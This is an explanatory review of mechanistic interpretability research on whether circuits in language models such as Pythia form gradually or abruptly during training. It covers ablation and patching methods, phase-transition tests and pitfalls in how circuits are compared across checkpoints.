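# Do neural network circuits form smoothly or by abrupt rewiring during training?

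## What is a circuit, and in what ways can it change during training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training process that sets the weights, but nobody designs the inner workings that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work inside, and much of it is about circuits. A circuit is the set of parts inside a network, and the connections between them, that produces one ability. Most of this research looks at models at the end of their main training, as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. A smaller body of work follows circuits during training, and researchers disagree about whether it shows steady growth, smooth change that is slow and then fast, or a sudden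 change of wiring.

Whether circuits form smoothly or abruptly affects how well anyone can predict what a model in training will be able to do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting when a model might learn a specific ability among the field's goals. If a circuit grows gradually, measuring the right internal quantity may give a warning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the opposite concern in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if an ability can appear with a little more training.

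### Training, loss and checkpoints

Most of the models in this literature are language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

Training lowers the loss through repeated steps. In each step, the training program runs the model on a new batch of text, computes the loss, and works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight alone moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

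Studying this process afterwards requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular steps. The best-known public collection is Pythia, a family of language models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained every size on the same text in the same order, using batches of 2,097,152 tokens for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens in total. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which makes 154 checkpoints. The models are small by current standards, but researchers still use them because the whole training history can be downloaded.

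### Inside a transformer

Pythia models, like almost all modern language models, are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the text by a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the one-billion-weight model, pythia-1b. The list passes through a stack of layers. Leaving aside some rescaling, the list after any layer equals the token's starting list plus everything that the components of the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream.

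Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weightings over that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result before adding it to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. Pythia-1b has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, so there are 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons where an ability might be located.

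### Nodes, edges and circuits

Since every component adds to the same stream, a later component can in principle use anything an earlier one wrote there. These connections can be drawn as a graph. In the version that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines, the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, an edge runs from one node to another that takes in its output, and each node's input is the sum of what arrives along its incoming edges. Even GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. A circuit for a task is the smallest part of this graph that still reproduces the model's behaviour on the task, and it often contains less than 5% of the edges.

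Researchers choose nodes partly for convenience. Some divide the network more finely and treat single neurons as nodes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that neither heads nor neurons are natural units, because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) say that a circuit for this task must at least detect that the subject is plural, carry that information from "keys" to the end of the phrase, and there raise the probability of the plural verb. They compare the sentence with "The key to the cabinet", where the next word should be "is". They measure the agreement gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. In the fully trained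 pythia-1b, the average gap was 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, or odds of roughly 32 to 1.

Yao and colleagues manually assembled a candidate circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They tested whether the model depends on it by using ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. When they fixed the activity of these 19 components at its average over many similar sentences, the gap in favor of the right verb fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76, or odds of about 2 to 1.

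Patching instead tests what information the components carry. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs it requires: one on the original text, one on the altered text, and one in which a chosen component is given its activity from the other run while the rest of the model computes as usual. Yao and colleagues ran pythia-1b on the singular sentences but gave the 19 components their activity from the plural versions. The gap went from +3.48 to −2.29, so the model now favoured "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Making the subject itself plural would have taken the gap to −3.48, so the patch produced 83% of that shift.

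To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers leave it intact and disrupt the rest of the model. Hanna and colleagues run the model on a sentence such as "The keys on the cabinet", but replace the value on every edge outside the circuit with its value from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still predicts "are", the circuit is faithful. They scale the result so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model reading the altered sentence, and they looked for circuits that scored at least 0.85 with 1 or 2% of the edges. Tigges and colleagues accepted circuits that reached 80% of the whole model's performance. A circuit can score highly and still be incomplete, because the model may have a backup mechanism that the test disables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also measures completeness,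 which means that ablating only the circuit should hurt performance about as much as ablating every node.

These figures depend on how the ablation is done as well as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind any ablation, including whether to intervene on nodes or edges and whether to replace the original activity with zeros, averages or activity from another text. Zeros are the riskiest replacement because they can push a model so far from its normal range that it breaks even when the ablated part was unimportant.

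### Behaviour, components and algorithm

A change in a circuit can be a change in the model's behaviour on the task, in the components (the nodes and edges that produce that behaviour), or in the algorithm (the procedure those components carry out). Each can change while the other two stay the same. To illustrate, suppose someone inspects a hypothetical model at four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" | Head that carries the subject's number | Procedure |
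|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | head 5 | use the number of the first noun |
| B | 70% | head 5 | use the number of the first noun |
| C | 70% | head 9 | use the number of the first noun |
| D | 70% | head 9 | find the verb's subject and use its number |

From A to B only the behaviour changes. Head 5 sends the same signal as before but more strongly, and the signal now outweighs a general bias towards "is". Yao and colleagues found a similar bias early in training, at steps 256 and 512, when their models gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject. From B to C a different head takes over the same job, with no effect on the answers. This is rewiring, a change in which nodes and edges carry a behaviour rather than in their strength. From C to D the same components switch to a different procedure. A test made up of sentences like this one would not detect this change, because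 the first noun is always the subject, but a sentence beginning "Near the door the keys" would reveal it.

This division resembles one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying brains and other information-processing systems, and that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Marr separated the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with Marr's example of a cash register, where the task is addition and anything from gears to silicon can carry out the steps. Marr's top level matches behaviour only loosely, because it also covers the ideal solution to the problem, while behaviour is what the model actually does, including its mistakes.

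Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia models, a role passed from some attention heads to others while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Such a change is harder to establish than the table suggests, because several sets of components can produce the same behaviour, and each set can be interpreted as more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every possible circuit in a tiny network trained on XOR, which gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. It found 85 that made no errors, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average.

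Larger models have the same problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. Within the same frozen model, the lists of edges differed between frequency bands, but edges found with one band also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million weights, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different lists of edges from two checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of rewiring, unless someone also shows that the old edges no longer perform the task.

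### Sudden in training, or sudden with size

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to study how models change during training and with scale, and people call both kinds of change sudden. Training changes a single network, so the question is how fast it changed from step to step. Models of different sizes are separate networks, which researchers usually compare after training. Pythia has a model with 410 million weights and one with a billion, but none in between. If the larger model can do something the smaller one cannot, that difference is not a case of a network rewiring itself.

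A leap on one axis does not imply a leap on the other. An ability that only large models possess may have grown slowly in each of them. Models of many sizes may also pick up an ability at the same point in training. On the simple tasks that Tigges and colleagues tracked, most models learned at similar token counts, whatever their size. Some findings involve both axes. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, the accuracy of their models with 2.8 billion or more weights began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. Earlier checkpoints did not show this dependence, and smaller models mostly never did.

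### Why the weights never jump

There is a limit on how suddenly a network can change during training. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and moves the weight by α × m/√v, where α is a small number called the learning rate. The fraction m/√v seldom exceeds 1 in size, so the learning rate roughly caps the move, as Kingma and Ba (2014) showed in *Adam*. The learning rate for pythia-1b was 0.0003. Even in the extreme case, where a weight's gradient has been zero at every earlier step, Adam's default settings would keep the move below 0.001. And because a transformer's output probabilities vary continuously with its weights, an arbitrarily small move never makes the output jump.

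So when researchers call a change in training discrete, they may mean that it was fast compared with something else. Over the 1,000 steps between two Pythia checkpoints, a weight that moved in the same direction every time could travel 0.3, a thousand times the cap on a single step. Whether a change counts as fast also depends on the comparison. At step 512, none of the models that Yao and colleagues studied got even 2% of the agreement pairs right, and by step 2,000 the median across ten training runs of pythia-410m was 96.9%. Most of the rise fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000. It looks sudden on an ordinary time axis because those steps are under 1% of the whole run, but gradual on a logarithmic axis because they are as long as all the training before them. If "abrupt" means taking a small share of the training time so far, these checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the change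 was abrupt. Most of it could have happened in a few dozen steps.

The other possibility is that the jump comes from how researchers describe the model. If the probability of "are" rises from 49.9% to 50.1% at the expense of "is", the model goes from wrong to right on a sentence that needs "are", though it has hardly changed internally. Similarly, if a researcher counts an attention head as part of the circuit only when it accounts for at least half of the effect, a head whose share falls from 51% to 49% between two checkpoints disappears from the circuit diagram. To distinguish this from rewiring, researchers need to measure each head's contribution at each checkpoint and see whether one head's share fell substantially while another's grew, and over how many steps.

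## What do the rival accounts claim, and what evidence would tell them apart?

Such measurements could support any of five accounts of how circuits form. Three are rival descriptions of how fast a single change happens: steady growth, growth that is slow and then fast, and a true transition between separate states. The other two are staged assembly, in which sub-circuits form one after another, and turnover, in which components keep changing after the behaviour has settled.

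### The five accounts

On the steady-growth account, a circuit's components strengthen at a roughly constant rate, and any jump comes from how researchers score or add up the result. Nobody seems to defend this for every circuit, but Barez and colleagues describe two arguments that support it in part. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many abilities only appear to emerge suddenly because scoring is all-or-nothing, when the probability of the right answer had been rising smoothly. Singh and colleagues (2024) found that in small models many attention heads gradually took up a copying role, and that the sum of their contributions produced the sharp overall change. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) adds some evidence from BLOOM, a multilingual language model. It compared the circuits for verb agreement in different languages at eight checkpoints and found that they tended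 to grow more alike throughout training, although for some pairs of languages the similarity rose sharply and then levelled off.

A circuit can also grow smoothly but slowly at first and then quickly, because its parts depend on one another. A head that carries a subject's number to the end of the phrase is useless until later neurons respond to the number, and those neurons have nothing to respond to until the head supplies it. Each part therefore gets a weak gradient while the other is weak, and an improvement in either speeds up both. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to work by Saxe and colleagues (2014) on simplified networks, whose training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the loss has no slope but some directions lead downhill.

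Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, provide evidence for this kind of dependence. They took the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and the checkpoint just before it, then replaced the attention weightings of up to 16 heads in the earlier model with those from the later one. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the circuit must already have been largely in place. They also trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. When they biased the heads towards the correct inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

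A true transition would move a network between separate states at a critical value of some quantity. Most proposals of this kind concern grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Rubin and colleagues (2024) proposed such a transition for two-layer networks. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the delay to a barrier in the loss that the network must cross. They note that Zhang and colleagues looked for the kind of barrier Rubin's group had proposed, found none, and suggested a slow, glass-like relaxation instead.

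In the general version of staged assembly, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model acquires discrete abilities, each perhaps abruptly, but the overall loss falls smoothly because the abilities matter for different amounts of text. In the specific version, the parts of a single circuit form in stages. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked three functions across public checkpoints of the OLMo-2 family of models, using prompts that contain labels. Copying a repeated label was already present at the first checkpoint examined. Withholding a label when none had been repeated came later. The one-billion-weight model gave a label in at least 60% of such cases at each of the first three checkpoints, and in at most 17% at each of the last three. Retrieving the label for the correct class came last, and only in the seven-billion-weight model. The checkpoints were up to trillions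 of tokens apart, so they show the order of the stages but not how quickly each one developed.

Stages can also make behaviour worse for a while. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested prompts that name two entities and ask about one of them. A component that suppresses the wrong entity was weak while the model did badly, and became substantial as the model recovered. Verb agreement showed no comparable reversal, and the distracting noun had a small positive effect at every checkpoint.

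The main evidence for turnover, in which new components take over a circuit's task during training, comes from Tigges et al. and Yao et al. Early in training, two attention heads in pythia-1b carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. A third head did so later, while the model continued to predict the correct verb form.

The table lists what researchers should see under each account. A component's strength here means how much the behaviour suffers without it. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes measuring this by ablating heads at every checkpoint. The ablations had no effect early in training but impaired the ability once the model had acquired it.

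| Account | Behaviour | Strength of components | Circuit membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Steady rise, or a jump if the score is all-or-nothing | Steady rise | Nodes join one by one as they pass the cut-off |
| Slow, then fast | Flat, then steep, but smooth when checkpoints are close | Linked components speed up together | Many nodes join in a short window |
| True transition | Jump or kink at a critical value, sharper in larger systems | Jump or kink at the same value | One set gives way to another, or a new set appears |
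| Staged assembly | Several rises, perhaps with dips between | Each sub-circuit rises in turn | Blocks of nodes join in a repeatable order |
| Turnover | Level | Some components weaken as others strengthen | Keeps changing |

The first three accounts exclude one another only when they describe the same change at the same level. For instance, components might grow steadily while the behaviour strengthens slowly and then quickly. Staged assembly is compatible with any of the three, since each stage could be steady, accelerating or abrupt. Turnover is also compatible with any of them, because it starts after the behaviour has formed, and each handover from one head to another has its own speed.

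### Time axis and cut-off

The easiest test is to plot the curve against training time on both a linear and a logarithmic axis. A linear axis makes early changes look sudden, as it did with verb agreement, and a logarithmic axis does the same to late ones. A change that takes 1,000 steps but starts at step 100,000 looks vertical on a logarithmic axis because it fills only about a seventieth of the space given to a doubling of training time. A change that looks steep on both axes is a better candidate for something abrupt, because it took a small share of both the whole run and the training before it.

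Researchers can also vary the cut-off for counting an attention head as part of the circuit. If a head counts once it accounts for half of the effect, they can check when it would have counted at 30% or 70%. Those two points in training will be far apart if the head's share grew steadily, and close together if it changed suddenly. Better still, they can plot the head's share of the effect over training without any cut-off.

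Several groups have done this with real language models. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous measures. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. That is hard to reconcile with steady growth of the behaviour, but Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish slow-then-fast growth from a true transition.

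A jump can also have a cause outside the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B through the end of its training, when its developers switched to curated data and lowered the learning rate. Accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice test about copying colours, and from 2% to 37% on addition. A sudden change in the training data is enough to explain such a jump, without a critical point inside the network.

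### First-order and continuous transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a qualitative change in a material at a critical value of some quantity, such as temperature. Physicists describe it with an order parameter, a number that distinguishes the two phases, such as the strength of a magnet's magnetisation. *Recurrent neural networks that generalize from examples and optimize by dreaming* (2022) gives Paul Ehrenfest's classification of these transitions. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition, which physicists now usually call continuous, the order parameter changes continuously but its rate of change jumps. For example, the magnetisation of iron falls smoothly as the iron heats up, reaches zero at about 770 °C, and stays there.

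Only an infinite system can have such a jump or kink in the strict sense. Suppose a system has N parts and two possible states, and let x be the signed distance from the critical point, scaled so that each part adds x to the log-odds of the second state. The system is then in the second state with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)). This probability rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by about 4.4/N, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.0044 for a thousand. The curve is smooth for every finite N and becomes a step only in the limit of infinite N.

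A glass of water has so many molecules that the smoothing of its phase transitions is invisible. The circuit that Yao and colleagues assembled for verb agreement has only 19 components. A single steep curve from such a small system cannot establish a phase transition in the strict sense, so researchers have to look at how the curve changes as the system grows.

Most people who write about phase transitions in training use the term loosely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a "phase change" early in the training of language models, visible as a bump in the loss. Barez and colleagues say they use the term for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous. In this sense, growth that starts slowly and then speeds up is also a phase transition.

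The theory allows for either smooth or abrupt change. In networks simple enough to solve mathematically, *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) found no transition, a continuous transition or a discontinuous one, depending on the neurons' nonlinear function.

### Sharpening with size

If a steep curve reflects a true transition, it should keep getting steeper in larger systems, whereas the curve for what physicists call a smooth crossover stays rounded at any system size.

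In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a prime number p. They varied p and kept the network fixed because they considered a wider or deeper network a different kind of model rather than a larger version of the same system. For each of 13 primes, they trained networks on ten fractions of all possible sums, with 50 seeds each. They measured how much of the variation in each network's internal activity lay along its five strongest directions.

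With larger primes, activity changed from diffuse to concentrated over a narrower range of training fractions, around 0.39. Bi and colleagues also examined how much the seeds differed near that boundary. The peak of this variation should keep rising as the primes grow if the change is a true transition, but level off if it is a crossover. A rising curve fitted better, and its advantage grew in a follow-up with primes up to 397. They compared it with only one simple levelling-off curve, so other kinds of crossover remain possible.

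This is evidence for a true transition, but not for a fast one. Bi and colleagues varied the share of data and measured networks at the end of training, so their boundary separates the networks' final solutions. A network beyond that boundary might have taken thousands of steps to get there.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated training time as the quantity that drives a transition, as temperature does in a magnet. They trained 30 two-layer networks on addition modulo 97. Near the point where accuracy on new sums rose fastest, several quantities followed power laws of the kind that physicists find at continuous transitions. The exponents were within 1–10% of those that Chen and colleagues derived by merging neighbouring neurons into blocks. The match is suggestive, but the analogy is loose because the physics assumes a system that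 has settled at a given temperature, which a network in the middle of training has not done. Chen and colleagues call their physical terms effective descriptions.

*Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) and *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) both found sharper transitions in larger networks, but they varied the noise or the strength of the input rather than training time. No one seems to have run a comparable test on a circuit in real language models. Researchers could run a rough one on Pythia's eight model sizes if they retrained the models and saved far more checkpoints around the change.

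### Hysteresis

Very pure water can stay liquid when cooled well below 0 °C, but ice does not melt until it warms to 0 °C. This dependence on whether the temperature is falling or rising is an example of hysteresis. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) calls hysteresis a hallmark of first-order transitions, in which a barrier separates two possible states. The paper demonstrates it in a simulated network of spiking neurons by strengthening the connections and then weakening them over the same range.

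The equivalent test for a circuit would be to raise the share of relevant training data until the circuit forms, then lower it in the same network. If the circuit vanishes at the share where it appeared, there is no hysteresis. If it survives at a share too low for a fresh network to form it, the network may be stable both with and without the circuit at that share. Networks also take time to forget, so the experiment has to be run at several speeds. A gap between the shares where the circuit forms and vanishes will shrink at slower speeds if it comes only from this lag. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) took this precaution with saved training states of a small image model, although it varied an external push on the model's units rather than the training data.

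Ersoy and Wiesner worked out how a barrier could arise in a network with no nonlinear functions. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. For one feature with strength λ, target strength η and penalty setting β, the loss in a network of L layers is

½(λ − η)² + (β/2)λ^(2/L).

With three layers, the penalty grows as λ^(2/3), which is infinitely steep at zero. A small step away from zero therefore adds more penalty than the gain in accuracy offsets, even when a large step would be a net improvement, so a network that starts at zero stays there.

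An experiment with a network of 170 weights confirmed this. From random starting weights, the network learned both features of the data in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). With the same final settings but starting from a state produced by a stronger penalty, it stayed stuck for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. The escape time also varied with the learning rate and batch size as expected if random noise in the updates eventually pushes the network over the barrier.

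But Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put their network into the trap, and the randomly started network never entered it. Their result shows that a barrier can delay learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary training runs into one. Noise of this kind also can't explain all grokking, because Chen and colleagues used every training example at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and all 30 of their networks still grokked.

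*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) comes closest to a hysteresis test on a real language model. Pollanen fine-tuned Mistral-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a setting β that controls the strength of the tuning. Models trained at β = 0.01 throughout averaged +0.29 on logic questions, while models trained first at 0.02 and then at 0.01 averaged −0.12. The second group also trained for twice as many steps, so the earlier β setting was not the only difference between the groups. The logic score was based on three questions, and Pollanen measured abilities without looking for circuits.

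Varma and colleagues (2023), cited by Barez and colleagues, made small networks that had grokked lose the ability again, which they called ungrokking. A full hysteresis test would compare the amount of data at which a network loses the ability with the amount at which it first gained it. Nobody seems to have measured either amount for a circuit in a single language model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, retrained a language model on mixtures with different shares of multiple-choice questions, but they used separate runs for each mixture and did not lower the share afterwards.

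### Two groups of runs

At a first-order transition both states are possible, so repeated runs at the critical point should fall into two groups with few in between. *Crossover from BKT to first-order transition induced by higher-order terms* (2025), a study of model magnets, adds that the gap between the groups should become emptier as the system grows. Bi and colleagues looked for two groups in their largest tasks and found only one. But another statistic at those sizes pointed towards a first-order transition, so they did not conclude which type it was.

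Zhao and colleagues compared real language models trained with different seeds and found two groups at the end of training, even with a continuous measure of loss. However, two groups at the same step are weak evidence for a true transition. If every run improved smoothly over 500 steps, but the starting points were spread evenly over 10,000 steps, only about 5% of runs would be partway through improving at a typical moment in that period, and the rest would look like two separate groups. Baherwani and colleagues did find that Pythia models with different seeds acquired the same ability at very different steps.

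A more informative comparison would align the runs by when each one changed, then check closely spaced checkpoints for values between those before and after the change. Such intermediate values would appear if growth was slow and then fast, but not if the runs jumped between separate states.

### Sharing the work midway

When one route through the network replaces another, researchers can check whether both carry part of the signal during the transition. Yao and colleagues developed a way to do this for single neurons. They first changed a neuron's activity and measured the effect on the verb. Then they repeated the change while holding fixed what one attention head received from that neuron. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head, so the method can show whether a neuron uses one head, both or neither.

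Researchers studying pythia-1b found that a group of neurons stayed important throughout training but switched from one attention head to another. They describe the overall reorganisation as gradual. If both heads share the work at an intermediate checkpoint, that is evidence against a sudden switch, but an average over many sentences can give a false impression of sharing. The average looks the same whether every sentence uses both heads equally or half use only the old head and half only the new one, so the comparison needs to be made sentence by sentence.

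Algorithms can also mix. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two main algorithms, both of which place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplication. The Pizza algorithm averages their positions and determines which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. Networks with less flexible attention usually used Pizza, while those with more flexible attention usually used Clock, although every network got all the answers right.

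Zhong and colleagues call this a sharp phase transition, but they also suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids. Each network uses several circles, so it could apply the Clock algorithm to some and the Pizza algorithm to others. The experiment shows that two algorithms can differ in kind and still have working mixtures between them. However, it compares separate networks after training, so it does not show a single network changing its algorithm.

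### Models between two checkpoints

The last test builds models that never existed during training. Take the weights from two checkpoints, θ₁ and θ₂, and average them in different proportions. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard measure of what happens in between, the loss barrier. For two models with about the same loss 𝓛, and t running from 0 to 1, it is

max 𝓛((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − ½(𝓛(θ₁) + 𝓛(θ₂)).

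The loss barrier between two models is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average of their own losses. If the barrier is near zero, every model on that line works about as well as the original two, so the weights could have moved from one circuit to the other without a large rise in loss.

A high barrier is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues report a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two solutions must use different mechanisms if the straight line between them has an unavoidable barrier. But a barrier on that line does not show that the network had to jump from one checkpoint to the next, because training took a different route, through models that all worked. A low barrier also does not prove that the two mechanisms are the same.

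The test works best for turnover, because the behaviour is equally good at both checkpoints. When a circuit is still forming, the two checkpoints differ in performance, so researchers would have to look for a peak above the higher of the two losses. In both cases they should compute the loss on the task itself, because a failure in one small circuit barely affects the loss on ordinary text.

*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) applied the method to RoBERTa, an older language model. It fine-tuned two copies of each of several checkpoints from different points in training, then averaged the copies' weights. For checkpoints after step 6,250, the averaged models did as well as the copies. Because each pair of copies came from the same checkpoint, the experiment did not compare checkpoints from before and after a change in a circuit. That comparison seems to be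 untried in language models.

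## How is a circuit followed through training, and when does the method itself create a jump?

All of these tests depend on knowing which components produce a behaviour at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Researchers have to estimate this because they cannot read it directly from the weights. They run a procedure with several adjustable settings on every checkpoint and compare the results. Some of those settings can make steady growth look like a jump.

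### Finding a circuit at each checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues started with pairs of texts when they looked for circuits in Pythia. In one task, the original text is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Mary". The corrupted version ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the answer becomes "John". The choice of pair limits what the circuit can contain. For example, a component that detects only that a name should come next would behave the same way on both texts. Swapping its activity between them would change nothing, so the procedure would leave it out, however important it was to the model's answer.

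The second step scores each edge by how much performance would change if that edge alone carried its value from the corrupted text. Testing the edges one by one is too slow, because a graph with 32,491 edges, like that of GPT-2 small, would need about five million runs per pair of texts across 154 checkpoints.

Attribution patching estimates all the scores together from gradients. It multiplies the change in a component's activity between the two texts by the slope of performance with respect to that activity. The estimate fails where the slope is zero. Suppose performance rises one-for-one with a component's activity until the activity reaches 1, then levels off. If the activity is 3 on the original text and 0 on the corrupted one, swapping in the corrupted value would lower performance by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

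Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two texts, which is possible because a text enters the network as lists of numbers. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani give the version for a single component c:

score(c) = (a(x′) − a(x)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂a, summed over k = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

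Here, a is the component's activity, x and x′ are the original and corrupted texts, z and z′ are their numerical forms, L is the performance measure, and m is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues recommend five blends. In the example above, if the activity changes in proportion to the blend, the five blends give activities of 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, with slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true change of −1. The score for an edge uses the sender's change in activity and the slope at the receiver's input.

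The third step turns the scores into a circuit. Tigges and colleagues took the edges with the largest absolute scores and looked for the fewest that kept 80% of the whole model's performance. They used a binary search, which tests the middle of a range of sizes and then discards half the range. Their range ran from one edge to 5% of all edges, so about eleven tests would be enough for a graph like GPT-2 small's.

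A binary search for the smallest circuit is reliable only if adding edges never makes performance worse, but some components work against the right answer. Yao and colleagues found five such neurons in the verb-agreement circuit of pythia-1b, and ablating them widened the agreement gap by 25%. Components like these can make the search return a larger circuit than necessary.

### Attention patterns and single neurons

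Screening attention heads by what they attend to takes much less compute. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. To screen for one, researchers give the model a text in which token A is followed by token B and A later appears again, then measure how much of each head's attention goes from the second A to B. This needs no corrupted text and works even at checkpoints where the model cannot yet do the task.

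An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but not whether the rest of the model uses the head's output. So when Tigges and colleagues checked whether a circuit's algorithm had changed, they kept a head only if it scored above 10% on a test for its role and ablating it hurt performance.

Their curves for the growth of each type of head have a different problem. At each checkpoint they added up the scores of only the heads then in the circuit, so a head that enters the circuit adds its whole score at once, even if it has behaved the same way for thousands of steps.

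Yao and colleagues worked with single neurons and used another gradient method, relevance patching (RelP). They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the slope of the agreement gap. When computing the slope, they treated the network's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers, which makes it less noisy. They used the ranking only to choose candidates, then intervened on the top-ranked neurons together. The circuit size they reported is the smallest number of neurons for which ablation removed at least half of the agreement gap and patching produced at least half of the shift that changing the subject would.

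This check shows that the neurons matter, but the count is approximate because Yao and colleagues tested only sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on, and estimated the results for sizes in between. The lower part of the ranking also depends on details of the method. When they let slopes also pass through later MLP blocks, 42 of the top 50 neurons in pythia-1b stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. Membership is therefore less certain for the circuit of several hundred neurons they found early in training than for the small circuit they found later.

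### Comparing two circuits

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard similarity, the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share nothing, but random circuits also tend to score above 0. In a model with 256 heads, two random sets of 20 share 20 × 20/256, or about 1.6 heads, on average. About 38.4 heads are in at least one set, so the expected similarity is roughly 0.04. For two random sets of 100 heads, it is about 0.24. Similarity can therefore rise during training simply because the circuits get bigger.

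A change in a circuit's size can also look like replacement of its neurons. Yao and colleagues identified 42 neurons at the subject's position in pythia-1b at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of which were among the earlier 42. The Jaccard similarity is 0.5, even though the circuit only lost neurons. It would also be 0.5 if a circuit of 30 neurons had replaced 10 of them with new ones. Yao and colleagues avoided this confusion by dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 100% here.

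Tigges and colleagues smoothed their similarity curves with a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest value and half to earlier values. If the similarity dips from 0.8 to 0.2 at one checkpoint, the smoothed curve falls only to 0.5. Smoothing reduces random fluctuations, but it also makes a real jump look smaller and more gradual.

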